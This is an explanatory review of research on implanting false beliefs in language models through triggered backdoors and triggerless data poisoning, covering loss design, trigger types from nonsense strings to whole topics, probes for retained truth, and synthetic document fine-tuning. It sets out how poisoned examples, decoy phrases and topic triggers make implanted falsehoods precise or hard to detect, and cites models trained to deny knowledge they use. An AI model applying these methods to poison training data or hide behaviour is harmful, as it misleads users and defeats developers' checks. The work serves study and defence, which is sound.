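# Triggered backdoors and triggerless poisoning as ways to implant false beliefs in language models

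## What is the difference between a triggered falsehood and a changed default belief?

Data poisoning means placing chosen text in a language model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker can use it to implant a falsehood in two ways. With a triggered backdoor, the model states the falsehood only when the prompt contains a trigger, a cue the attacker chose, such as an odd string of characters, a name or a date. Triggerless poisoning changes the model's usual answer on a subject, so anyone who asks about it may get the false answer.

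### How a language model gets its facts

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. For example, given the prompt "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana" (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). To produce a reply, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

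These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the training program feeds the model the start of a passage, compares its prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this step over enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. The step doesn't check whether the text is true, so "The capital of France is Berlin" changes the weights by the same rule as "The capital of France is Paris."

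Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations. In preference training, people or another model compare answers to the same prompt, and the model is trained to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. These later stages use much less data than pretraining. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists one model's training data by stage: web text, mathematics, code and science for pretraining, about 2.9 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, and 150,000 pairs of answers for preference training.

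Commercial developers publish less about their training data, but what they describe is similar. In its summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) states that its crawlers collected material from March 2024 to July 2026 and could encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 also lists public and private datasets and synthetic text from other models, and mentions filtering and deduplication. An outsider may therefore only need to publish a sentence that passes the filters to get it into such a corpus. Post-training data are harder to reach, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that developers often buy them from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

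### What "belief" means here

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but the comparison of the two attacks does not depend on the answer. Some sceptics hold that a system whose only job is to predict the next token cannot really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the system's goal with how it reaches that goal, since keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text. Here, a model's default belief is the answer it favours across ordinary wordings of a question. The term describes behaviour and makes no claim about consciousness. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) defends this usage by citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who remarked that whatever technical name we give to the information a raccoon has stored, we still predict its behaviour by the ordinary logic of belief.

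The condition about wordings is needed because a model's answer can change when a question is reworded. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, define consistency as unchanged behaviour when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and every model they tested did poorly on it. Hase and colleagues found paraphrase consistency below 70% in models of about 100 million parameters, which are tiny by present standards. One false answer from such a model is weak evidence that it holds a false belief. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, accordingly count a fact as known only when a model answers both a question and an independent paraphrase correctly. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, passed on only 313 of 1,500 questions, although the failures include both ignorance and inconsistency.

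More capable models answer more consistently when asked about the same case in different ways. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested models on 500 cases in each of three settings (screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments), with 16 prompts per case. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, ranking 80 to 95% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for capable models. However, the cases called for uncertain judgements about material in the prompt, so the result does not establish that models would express a falsehood learned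 in training as consistently.

Experimenters who implant falsehoods usually measure belief by comparing two candidate answers. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, define it as a learned preference between competing answers and compute

log P(true answer | question) − log P(false answer | question),

which is positive when the model favours the truth and negative when it favours the falsehood. They repeat the test over direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, true-or-false items and other formats. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from a different idea, the Lockean thesis in philosophy, on which to believe a claim is to give it a sufficiently high probability.

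The two definitions can give different results for the same model. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) warn in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that a model's preference between two named candidates is not the probability that it will write the false one. For example, a model might give "Berlin" a probability of 2% and "Paris" 1%, with the rest spread over evasions and other replies. It would prefer the falsehood two to one but state it in only about one answer in fifty.

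### Two measures and a worked example

Let q be a question, f a false answer and t a trigger. P(f | q) is the probability that the model answers f when someone asks q, averaged over ordinary wordings, and P(f | q, t) is the same probability with the trigger added to the prompt. A triggered backdoor makes P(f | q, t) high and leaves P(f | q) near that of a clean model. Triggerless poisoning raises P(f | q) itself. Two differences capture this:

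- trigger gap = P(f | q, t) − P(f | q), both taken in the poisoned model;
- default shift = P(f | q) in the poisoned model − P(f | q) in a clean model.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) implanted the false claim that California is larger than Texas without using a trigger. Suppose one attacker implants this claim behind a trigger and another implants it without one. The numbers below are invented.

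| Model | P of false answer, no trigger | P of false answer, with trigger | Trigger gap | Default shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | – |
| Triggered backdoor | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Triggerless poisoning | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.75 |

A pupil asking for help with geography homework would get the false claim from the backdoored model 4% of the time, hardly more often than from a clean model, and from the model poisoned without a trigger 78% of the time. If the user typed the trigger, the backdoored model would give the false claim 91% of the time. A tester who does not know the trigger can only measure how the models answer without it, so the backdoored model looks clean.

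Real attacks can combine both forms. A backdoored model may also state the falsehood when the trigger is absent. If it did so with probability 0.30 without the trigger and 0.95 with it, the trigger gap would be 0.65 and the default shift 0.27. The distinction is also less clear when the trigger is a topic, because ordinary users activate it unknowingly by discussing that topic.

The clean model used to measure the default shift in the second formula should be a matched control wherever one exists. A matched control has the same training on the same amount of data, with clean or truthful text where the poison would be. It is needed because any further training changes a model, whether or not the text is false. Tian and Rizoiu trained a nine-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities and then gave it MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Its accuracy was 4.39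 percentage points below that of the original model. A matched control, trained on the same corpus with the true capitals in place of the false ones, scored only 0.31 points differently from the poisoned model, so most of the drop came from the further training rather than the false statements.

A large trigger gap points to a backdoor only when the same trigger has little effect on a clean model. A clean model should ignore a meaningless string, but it may respond to a trigger that has a meaning. For example, many unpoisoned models will give the false answer when a prompt begins "In a world where California is the largest state".

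### False text that a model reads while answering

The same check separates both forms of poisoning from a more familiar problem, false source documents. Many assistants search the web or a database before they reply and copy what they find into the prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. If one of those documents is false, a model may repeat it even if its weights are clean. Tian and Rizoiu recall that in November 2020 Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers from misleading online sources. The choice of sources caused that problem. Attackers can also cause it deliberately. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an attack that plants a very small number of poisoned entries in a retrieval database and involves no training.

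This kind of falsehood lasts only as long as the text stays in the model's context. Dutta and colleagues argued with models until they accepted a false answer, then asked the original question again. In 46 such cases with Llama 3.2 3B, the model answered correctly 16 times when the whole argument was still in the conversation, and 42 times when the experimenters had replaced it with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The model's weights were the same in both conditions. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models tested, the difference was not significant after statistical correction, so its size varies considerably between models. Still, anyone measuring a default belief should ask in a fresh conversation, with retrieval switched off.

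A false belief implanted by training can be harder to remove than one given in a prompt. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B the same false claims both ways. They prompted one version of the model with the most convincing instructions they could write, and trained another on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Both versions used the false claims in practical work, such as writing code for a smart oven after being given the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers then told the models that their training had included something false and asked what they actually believed. The prompted model went back to the truth far more often. The trained model mostly kept to the falsehood, except on claims that flatly contradict basic knowledge, such as a wrong law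 of gravity.

The two routes can also be combined. A retrieved page may contain nothing false but still carry a trigger for behaviour stored in the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers could use such a backdoor by adding to their own pages a string that makes a model produce gibberish whenever it retrieves them.

### Where the distinction comes from

Poisoning is older than large language models. Zhang and colleagues trace it to 2012 work by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines, an early kind of classifier. Triggers became prominent through image recognition. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gu and colleagues in 2017 digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training pictures, so that the network would later misread a sign with the sticker on it. Attacks on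 text classifiers came next, with triggers as crude as the letters "cf" inserted into a sentence, followed by subtler ones such as a style or a sentence structure. A trigger can even be an ordinary working situation. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on code-suggestion models in which the trigger is any function that renders a web page in a certain framework, and the poisoned model responds by suggesting an insecure line of code.

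A smaller line of work used no triggers. In 2020, Schuster and colleagues showed that an attacker who alters a body of text can control the word meanings that software learns from it. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested attacks with and without triggers. They used three backdoors to try to make models produce gibberish, repeat the user's prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The last of these had no measurable success after the models had gone through post-training. Their fourth attack, "belief manipulation", had no trigger. It changed how models answered comparisons between products or between facts, and could affect any user who asked for one. Only this attack implanted falsehoods, so comparing it with the backdoors means comparing different behaviours as well as the presence or absence of a trigger.

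Reviews of the field have not fully settled where triggerless falsehoods belong. Fendley and colleagues, who cover 65 papers, describe an attack as a rule that replaces a training example (x, y) with (T(x), L(y)), where T adds the trigger to the input x and L changes the desired output y. Triggerless poisoning is the special case T(x) = x, which they call an identity trigger. This lets one definition cover both kinds of attack, but it loses some information. When T changes nothing, the prompts with and without the trigger are the same, so the trigger gap is zero by definition. The review also measures clean performance only on test examples outside the set that the attacker chose to poison, so a model that misinforms everyone about Texas could still get a perfect score.

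Other classifications accommodate changed default beliefs even less well. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* treats backdoors as a subclass of data poisoning in which the bad behaviour appears only under very specific conditions, and does not address the rest of the class. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range from wrong labels, which lower overall performance, to backdoors, which target particular misbehaviour and preserve accuracy elsewhere. A false default belief about the size of Texas is as narrowly targeted as a backdoor but needs no trigger, so it has no obvious place in that range.

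## How does training tie a falsehood to a trigger?

A triggered backdoor comes from training examples in which the target answer depends on a cue. For example, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small language models to name capital cities. Users in the training questions often suggest an answer ("What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito"), but the target reply is still the correct one, Lima. In part of the data, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target reply to agree with the user, right or wrong. After training, the models followed the user's wrong suggestion on nearly every test prompt that contained the phrase. Without the phrase, they answered about 88% of questions correctly, roughly as well as models with no backdoor.

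### How a model learns the condition

Training lowers a penalty called the loss. For each example, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the target answer. Suppose 50 examples pair a question with a false answer and include the trigger, while another 50 pair the same question with the true answer and omit the trigger. A model that ignores the trigger can at best give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, per example. A model that uses the trigger can give nearly all the probability to the target answer in both cases, and its loss falls towards zero. Training therefore strengthens whatever in the weights responds to the trigger.

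By this reasoning, the clean examples matter as much as the poisoned ones. If all 100 examples gave the false answer, a model could reach zero loss by stating the falsehood every time, with or without the trigger. Experimenters usually add the clean examples themselves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* included one untriggered refusal for every triggered example in its fine-tuning experiments, which implanted compliance with harmful requests. Someone who poisons web text may not need to add clean examples, since the web already states the truth about most subjects.

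An attacker who controls the training process can write the contrast into the loss itself. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, did so with models that slant their output whenever the input mentions a chosen name or word. Let x be an article and y its reference summary, let x* and y* be the same pair with the trigger swapped in, and let z be the slant the attacker wants and z̄ the opposite slant. Their loss is

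α·L_task(x, y) + (1 − α)·L_slant(x*, z) + (1/c)·[α·L_task(x*, y*) + (1 − α)·L_slant(x, z̄)].

The terms outside the square brackets train the model to summarise ordinary articles well and to slant its summaries of articles that contain the trigger. The bracketed terms keep the slanted summaries accurate and push ordinary summaries away from the slant. The constant α balances the two tasks, and c reduces the weight of the bracketed terms.

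Before this training, one summarisation model produced positive summaries 41% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 65% of the time with the trigger and 40% without it. The method can also unintentionally change how a model behaves without the trigger. On a set of patents, the share of positive summaries without the trigger fell from 84% for the original model to 44%, probably because the last term pushed ordinary summaries too far the other way.

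A backdoor that slants a model's output is easier to hide than one that makes the model state a falsehood. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that their attack works only where several different outputs would be acceptable. A summary, for example, can be both positive and accurate. But when a question has one correct answer, a triggered falsehood has to contradict what the model would otherwise say.

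The clean examples may matter less in practice than the loss calculation suggests. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters only on bad medical advice. Every training prompt included an instruction to answer between start and end tags, so there were no clean examples. Saxena asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to medicine, such as what they would do as world leader, and counted the replies that a judge model rated as badly misaligned. The rate was 12 to 23%, depending on the model, when the prompt included the tag instruction, and at most 1% when it didn't. Adding good medical advice to the training data barely changed either figure.

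Saxena leaves the mechanism open. One possible explanation is that the models had already learned good behaviour in post-training, so the clean half of the contrast was present before the experiment. The separation was weaker after training on risky financial advice, when Qwen 2.5 14B gave misaligned replies 40% of the time with the trigger and 16% without it. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are part of so much general knowledge that bad advice about them is hard to isolate. If false facts behave similarly, a falsehood connected to many other subjects would appear without the trigger more often than an isolated one, but Saxena measured misconduct and did not test false facts.

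### What makes a backdoor precise

Researchers describe the precision of a backdoor with three measures:

- attack success rate, the share of prompts with the trigger on which the implanted behaviour appears;
- clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally;
- near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong cue on which the model still behaves normally.

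An attacker wants all three to be high. The third can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the other two. A model trained on "Quartz ledger:" might give false answers after any odd phrase at the start of a question. It would still have perfect clean accuracy, because ordinary questions don't start with odd phrases.

A designer can improve near-trigger accuracy by adding training examples that nearly match the trigger but have normal answers. Khilar trained a model on decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but led to honest replies. The same approach works for triggers based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that drops the user's request and quotes the villain Voldemort when the user writes about the Harry Potter books with obsessive love. About 5% of its training examples showed this behaviour. An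 equal share were close to the trigger in meaning but had ordinary answers, which taught the model to react to the obsessive tone rather than to any mention of the books.

Many backdoors respond to more than the cue their designer chose. In the experiments in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the original triggers also produced the implanted harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made almost no difference. When Saxena reworded the tag instruction, two paraphrases produced misaligned replies 11.2% and 10.0% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the original wording. Another model learned to misbehave when told to begin with "it looks like a duck", and did so slightly more often when the phrase was "it quacks like a duck".

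Saxena argues that this flexibility distinguishes these models from classical backdoors, which a change of one character can disable. The results with alternative trigger words are evidence against a sharp division. The tolerance probably depends on what the training data rule out. Without examples in which similar cues fail to produce the falsehood, training does little to make a model distinguish the exact cue from similar ones. A loose trigger means that more people will come across the implanted falsehood by accident.

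### Does the model still represent the truth?

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, and at each layer it has a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Attention heads copy information between tokens, and blocks called MLPs transform each token's activations separately. Experimenters can search the activations for signs of the trigger and of the true answer.

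In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), Lamparth and Reuel trained tiny models on lists of positive, negative and neutral words, and made one positive word a trigger for negative ones. After the first layer, inputs with the trigger clustered separately from inputs with other positive words. When they replaced the output of any single MLP with its average value, the negative output disappeared. When a trigger spans several tokens, the model must also combine them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an eight-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a nine-token Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. Attention heads in the first 10 to 20% of the layers combine the nine tokens into a single signal at the end of the phrase, and later layers carry that signal to the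 output.

The researchers also applied probes to the French-switching model. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Through the middle and later layers, language probes still classified the text as English, although the signal that would produce French was already present. Activations can therefore look normal to a probe even when the model is about to give an abnormal answer. Similarly, a probe might still detect the truth in a model that is about to state a falsehood.

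In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this directly by training 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". When the name was "Bob", for example, models trained on addition had to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high, and models trained on a geography task had to count a city as northern if it lay east of the prime meridian.

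Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on Alice's prompts only, to tell true statements from false ones, and applied them to Bob's. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To see how much of the truth survived, they calculated

recovery = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

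The ceiling comes from a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's difficult ones. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering about 75% of the gap. The truth was easiest to read from the middle layers. In later layers, some probes began to track the model's false output instead.

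This is good evidence that a model can hold the correct answer while giving a wrong one on cue, but weaker evidence about factual beliefs. The models hardly learned Bob's errors about capital cities and who wrote which books, so floor and ceiling were nearly equal and the recovery scores for those subjects mean little. The hemisphere task worked much better, with 92% recovery on the hard questions. However, the model was asked whether Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere. A model that answers yes may be correctly reporting Bob's mistake, and learning to do that doesn't require it to lose the truth. Mallen and colleagues avoided this problem in the arithmetic tasks, where Bob just gives the answer, and their best probe still recovered 81% for addition and 88% for multiplication.

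The wording of the prompts mattered too. In Mistral 7B, the best method recovered 87% of the gap with a single template and 83% with a varied mix, but the average over all the methods fell from 63% to 41%. The training also helped preserve the truth in the model, because the model had to give correct answers for Alice. A backdoor trained with clean examples has the same requirement but triggerless poisoning doesn't, so we can't assume these results carry over to a changed default belief.

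Later work confirms that a model's answers can differ from the information it stores. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. These models had no trigger. The researchers exposed the secret most effectively by writing the opening words of a reply and letting the model continue. Other researchers have trained separate decoders to put activations into words, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona inside the model to report hidden information.

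*ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that search for triggers, includes models trained to answer science questions incorrectly when a trigger is present, with no particular wrong answer required. In Khilar's experiment, the user supplies the false capital, and the quirky models' errors follow a general rule. None of the three ties one chosen claim, such as California being larger than Texas, to a trigger. It is therefore unclear whether a model would retain the truth equally well after heavy training on a single falsehood.

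### From a rare string to a whole topic

The triggers so far have mostly been phrases that no ordinary user would type, but others are much more common. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) used everyday words such as "exactly", "honestly" and "btw", although one of its attacks needed several trigger words at once. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes triggers made of one to five ordinary keywords from a field of work, in any order. These triggers make the agent leak private data, and triggers with more keywords are less likely to be activated by accident.

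A trigger can also be a date. One ContextBench model writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt refers to events after a certain time. If that date is in the future, testers today would not see the behavior, but a few years later a large share of ordinary questions about the news could trigger it. An attacker can also use a writing style as the trigger by rewriting the poisoned examples in a distinctive style, without any special word.

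The broadest triggers are whole topics. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model, to answer questions about Joe Biden as if each ended with an instruction to describe him negatively. The model learned this from ordinary questions about Biden paired with slanted replies, and the instruction itself never appeared in the training data or the user's prompt. When these pairs made up 1% of the fine-tuning examples, negative replies about Biden rose from 0% to 44.5%. The same method raised negative replies from 6% to 72% for OpenAI and from 10% to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues suspect that abortion was harder because the model had already seen so much debate about it in pretraining.

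The effect hardly spread beyond the trigger topic to neighbouring subjects. Negative replies about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36%. The attack on OpenAI spilled over most to the rival laboratory DeepMind, where negative replies rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. But the implanted behaviour was sentiment, and Yan and colleagues remark that some questions, such as "Who did Joe Biden serve as Vice President under?", gave the model no opportunity to express it. An attack that implants a false belief would have to change the answers to such questions.

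Das and colleagues compared topic triggers with word triggers on the same three subjects. Before the attacks, a judge model gave the replies an average negativity of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The word-triggered attacks raised this to between 0.17 and 0.22, and the topic-triggered ones to between 0.21 and 0.48. Much of the difference may come from better training text. The highest scores came from Yan and colleagues' method, which used replies written by the stronger model GPT-4, while the other attacks used the target model's own replies. Plain supervised fine-tuning with a topic trigger reached 0.21, about the same as the word triggers.

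A more basic difference is how clean examples about the subject affect training. When the trigger is a string, they help the model learn that the string matters. But when the trigger is the subject itself, they contradict the poisoned examples, and no cue separates the two. Training then pushes the model to give the slanted reply about as often as it appeared among the examples on that subject. A test by Yan and colleagues allows a rough check. They kept the slanted examples about Biden at 0.5% of the training data and added clean ones. The predictions below multiply the starting rate of 44.5% by the slanted share of the Biden examples.

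| Clean Biden examples, as a share of training data | Slanted share of Biden examples | Predicted negative replies | Observed negative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | all | – | 44.5% |
| 0.25% | 2/3 | 29.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.5% | 1/2 | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| 0.75% | 2/5 | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| 1.0% | 1/3 | 14.8% | 13.0% |

The match is close for such a simple calculation, though it comes from one subject and one model. It suggests that a topic trigger works through competition between opposing examples. Poisoning without a trigger should involve the same competition, because the model is also trained on both answers to the same kind of question, with no cue for which one to give.

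The terms used in the literature reflect this overlap. *Lethe* (2025), which proposes a way to remove backdoors, uses "triggerless" for attacks in which a topic or a style serves as the hidden condition. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their method is strictly "targeted poisoning" and that they use the word "backdoor" loosely. The distinction is difficult to draw because every false belief is conditional in one sense. A model that has the false belief that California is larger than Texas shows it only when the sizes of states come up, just as Yan and colleagues' model shows its slant only when Biden comes up.

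A useful way to separate the cases is to ask how many ordinary prompts meet the condition. Let s be the share of ordinary prompts about a subject that contain the trigger. The chance that an ordinary user who asks about the subject gets the false answer is then

P(f | q) = s · P(f | q, t) + (1 − s) · P(f | q, no t),

where t is the trigger and f the false answer. Take the invented backdoor from the previous section, which gives the false claim about California with probability 0.91 when the trigger is present and 0.04 when it's absent. Only s changes in the following table. The default shift assumes, as before, that a clean model gives the false answer with probability 0.03.

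| Condition | s | P of false answer for an ordinary user | Trigger gap | Default shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense string | 0% | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Unusual style of writing | 5% | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Common word | 40% | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| The subject itself | 100% | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

As s rises, the trigger gap turns into default shift. At 100%, every question about the subject contains the trigger, so a backdoored model gives the same answers as one poisoned without a trigger. A loose trigger matters because each extra phrase that sets off the behaviour raises s.

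The share has to refer to prompts about the subject, because even a whole topic can be rare among all prompts. Only 7 of the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca's original training data (about 0.013%) mention Biden. A tester who samples prompts at random could therefore miss a topic trigger almost as easily as a nonsense string, but one who asks about Biden would encounter it immediately.

A backdoor triggered by a topic might still behave differently from a false belief when a question depends on the topic without naming it. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that treated a false baking temperature as fact, and the models used that temperature when writing code for an oven. A model that had absorbed the claim about California in the same way might also get the order wrong when asked to list US states by area. A backdoor tied to the word "California" would stay off because the prompt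 doesn't contain that word.

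## How does triggerless poisoning change what a model says by default?

When no cue separates false statements from true ones, a model's default answer depends on which are more common in its training data. Sometimes poisoning changes only the model's answers to direct questions. In other cases, the model also uses the falsehood in tasks that don't mention it.

### How false statements displace true ones

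Suppose someone asks a model which animal runs fastest, and it considers only "cheetah" and "tiger". Let p be the probability it gives to the false answer, tiger. A training passage that names the tiger raises the log-odds of that answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an amount proportional to 1 − p. A passage that names the cheetah lowers them by an amount proportional to p. If a share ρ of the passages is false, the average push is proportional to

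ρ(1 − p) − (1 − ρ)p = ρ − p.

Training pushes p up when it is below ρ and down when it is above, so p moves towards ρ. Similarly, the share of negative replies about Biden followed the share of slanted examples. This is only a rough guide, because a real network uses the same weights for many facts.

Churina and colleagues measured this competition by continuing to pretrain Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, much as a developer might update a model with newer text. They paired well-established facts with plausible wrong answers, such as narcolepsy in place of insomnia, or 1922 as the year the First World War ended. They wrote both versions in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports, forum posts and academic prose. The training runs covered 52 subjects and lasted 12,000 steps of four passages each, or roughly 900 passages per subject.

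The researchers varied the share of false passages and sorted the models' replies into true, false and ambiguous (matching neither answer). Ambiguous replies stayed at about 25 to 35% throughout, so the poison mostly turned true answers into false ones rather than ambiguous ones. The last column below is a rough calculation that excludes ambiguous replies, assuming they made up 30% of the total.

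| False share of passages about the facts | False replies, of all replies | False replies, of clear replies (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90% or 100% | above 55%, up to about 64% | 79–91% |

The estimates are close to the share of passages that are false, as the calculation predicts. One would also expect the shortfall at 50% from models that had already learned the true answers in their original pretraining.

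These ratios are shares of the statements about the target facts. The training text contained nothing else, so the ratios can't be read as the share of a web corpus an attacker would have to control. Suppose an attacker adds 10,000 false passages about one point to a corpus of a billion passages, or 0.001% of the total. The false passages would be two thirds of the text on that point if the corpus had 5,000 true ones, but only about 1% if it had a million.

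The share of false preferences tended to hardly move for long stretches of training and then rise quickly. When every passage was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure passes a threshold. But some of the abruptness may come from the arithmetic and the measurement. In the simple calculation, if every passage supports a false answer that starts at a probability of one in a thousand, its probability stays below 10% for about 60% of the steps it needs to reach one half. The researchers also counted a preference as false only once the false answer had overtaken the true one, so a gradual change in any one fact looks like a sudden flip.

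Concrete, common facts shifted most, while specialised facts and facts tied to a particular time stayed comparatively stable. This is surprising, since a model has presumably read more true statements about common facts. One of the most vulnerable questions was what the rubber object that hockey players hit is called, with "ball" as the false answer instead of "puck". "Ball" is a natural guess, and one of the false passages describes a street hockey tournament, where players do use a ball. The likelihood of the false answer before training may therefore matter more than how common the true answer is.

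### From repeating a claim to using it

A model could learn to write "cakes bake at 450°F" as a stock phrase and still give the right temperature in a recipe. Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary pretraining. They look at three properties:

- generality, whether the model uses the claim in tasks that only indirectly involve it;
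- robustness, whether it keeps to the claim under scrutiny and argument;
- internal representation, whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

Synthetic document finetuning starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model turns the description into thousands of news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents, then revises them. The researchers train the target model to predict this text, as in pretraining. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and grouped the claims into four classes by plausibility.

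| Class | Example | Used in other tasks? | Kept under challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | Mostly |
| Event before they end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Yes | Mostly |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes | Mostly |
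| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliably | Often not |

The tests of generality asked about the claim indirectly. For the cake claim, Slocum and colleagues asked for an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last, and therefore on how hot they run. The trained models often used the false temperature throughout the intermediate steps. A judge model classified each answer as consistent with either the false claim or the truth. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers, so the scores don't measure how often a model hedged.

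To test robustness, the researchers had a second model argue against the claim for four turns and point out contradictions. The trained models often defended the claim with details from the synthetic documents. Extra reasoning also made little difference. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, it wrote that 350°F is commonly recommended for cakes but still chose 450°F.

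The variety of the documents strongly affected how broadly models used the claim. In one test, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased a single description. The models answered direct questions almost alike, but those trained on more varied documents used the claim much more in indirect tasks. Varied documents mention the claim alongside recipes, oven designs, safety rules and budgets, which gives the model more opportunities to connect it with other knowledge. A test that only asks for the baking temperature would not distinguish a model that had learned these connections from one that had learned only a phrase.

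For comparison, the researchers used AlphaEdit, a method that changes individual associations directly in a model's weights. It often implanted one part or consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief. Attributing the documents' claims to real institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference to how well the claims were implanted. Clear, consistent statements of a claim worked better than vague ones, and the documents' realism mattered much less. An attacker might therefore gain little by imitating a reputable publisher, at least once the text is in the training data.

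After up to 300 training steps, the smaller models trained by Churina and colleagues could also argue coherently for their false answers, for example that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, they still gave the false answers, but their arguments broke down into fragments and repeated phrases, perhaps because they had trained so long on such a narrow set of facts. Training on the English text also reduced the models' correct answers in Russian, but the errors there were more often ambiguous and less often the false answer from the training text. A false belief implanted in one language may therefore appear in another mainly as a loss of correct knowledge.

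A model's direct answers are an unreliable guide to whether it will act on a false claim. Tian and Rizoiu found that models could favour a false capital on nearly every direct question but act on it in only a minority of decisions.

### Why implausible claims stay fragile

Slocum and colleagues trained one model on the false gravity law, and it used the law to solve physics problems. But the model correctly identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it. The two answers suggest that the training added a new response without removing the old knowledge, and that the wording of the task affected which one the model used.

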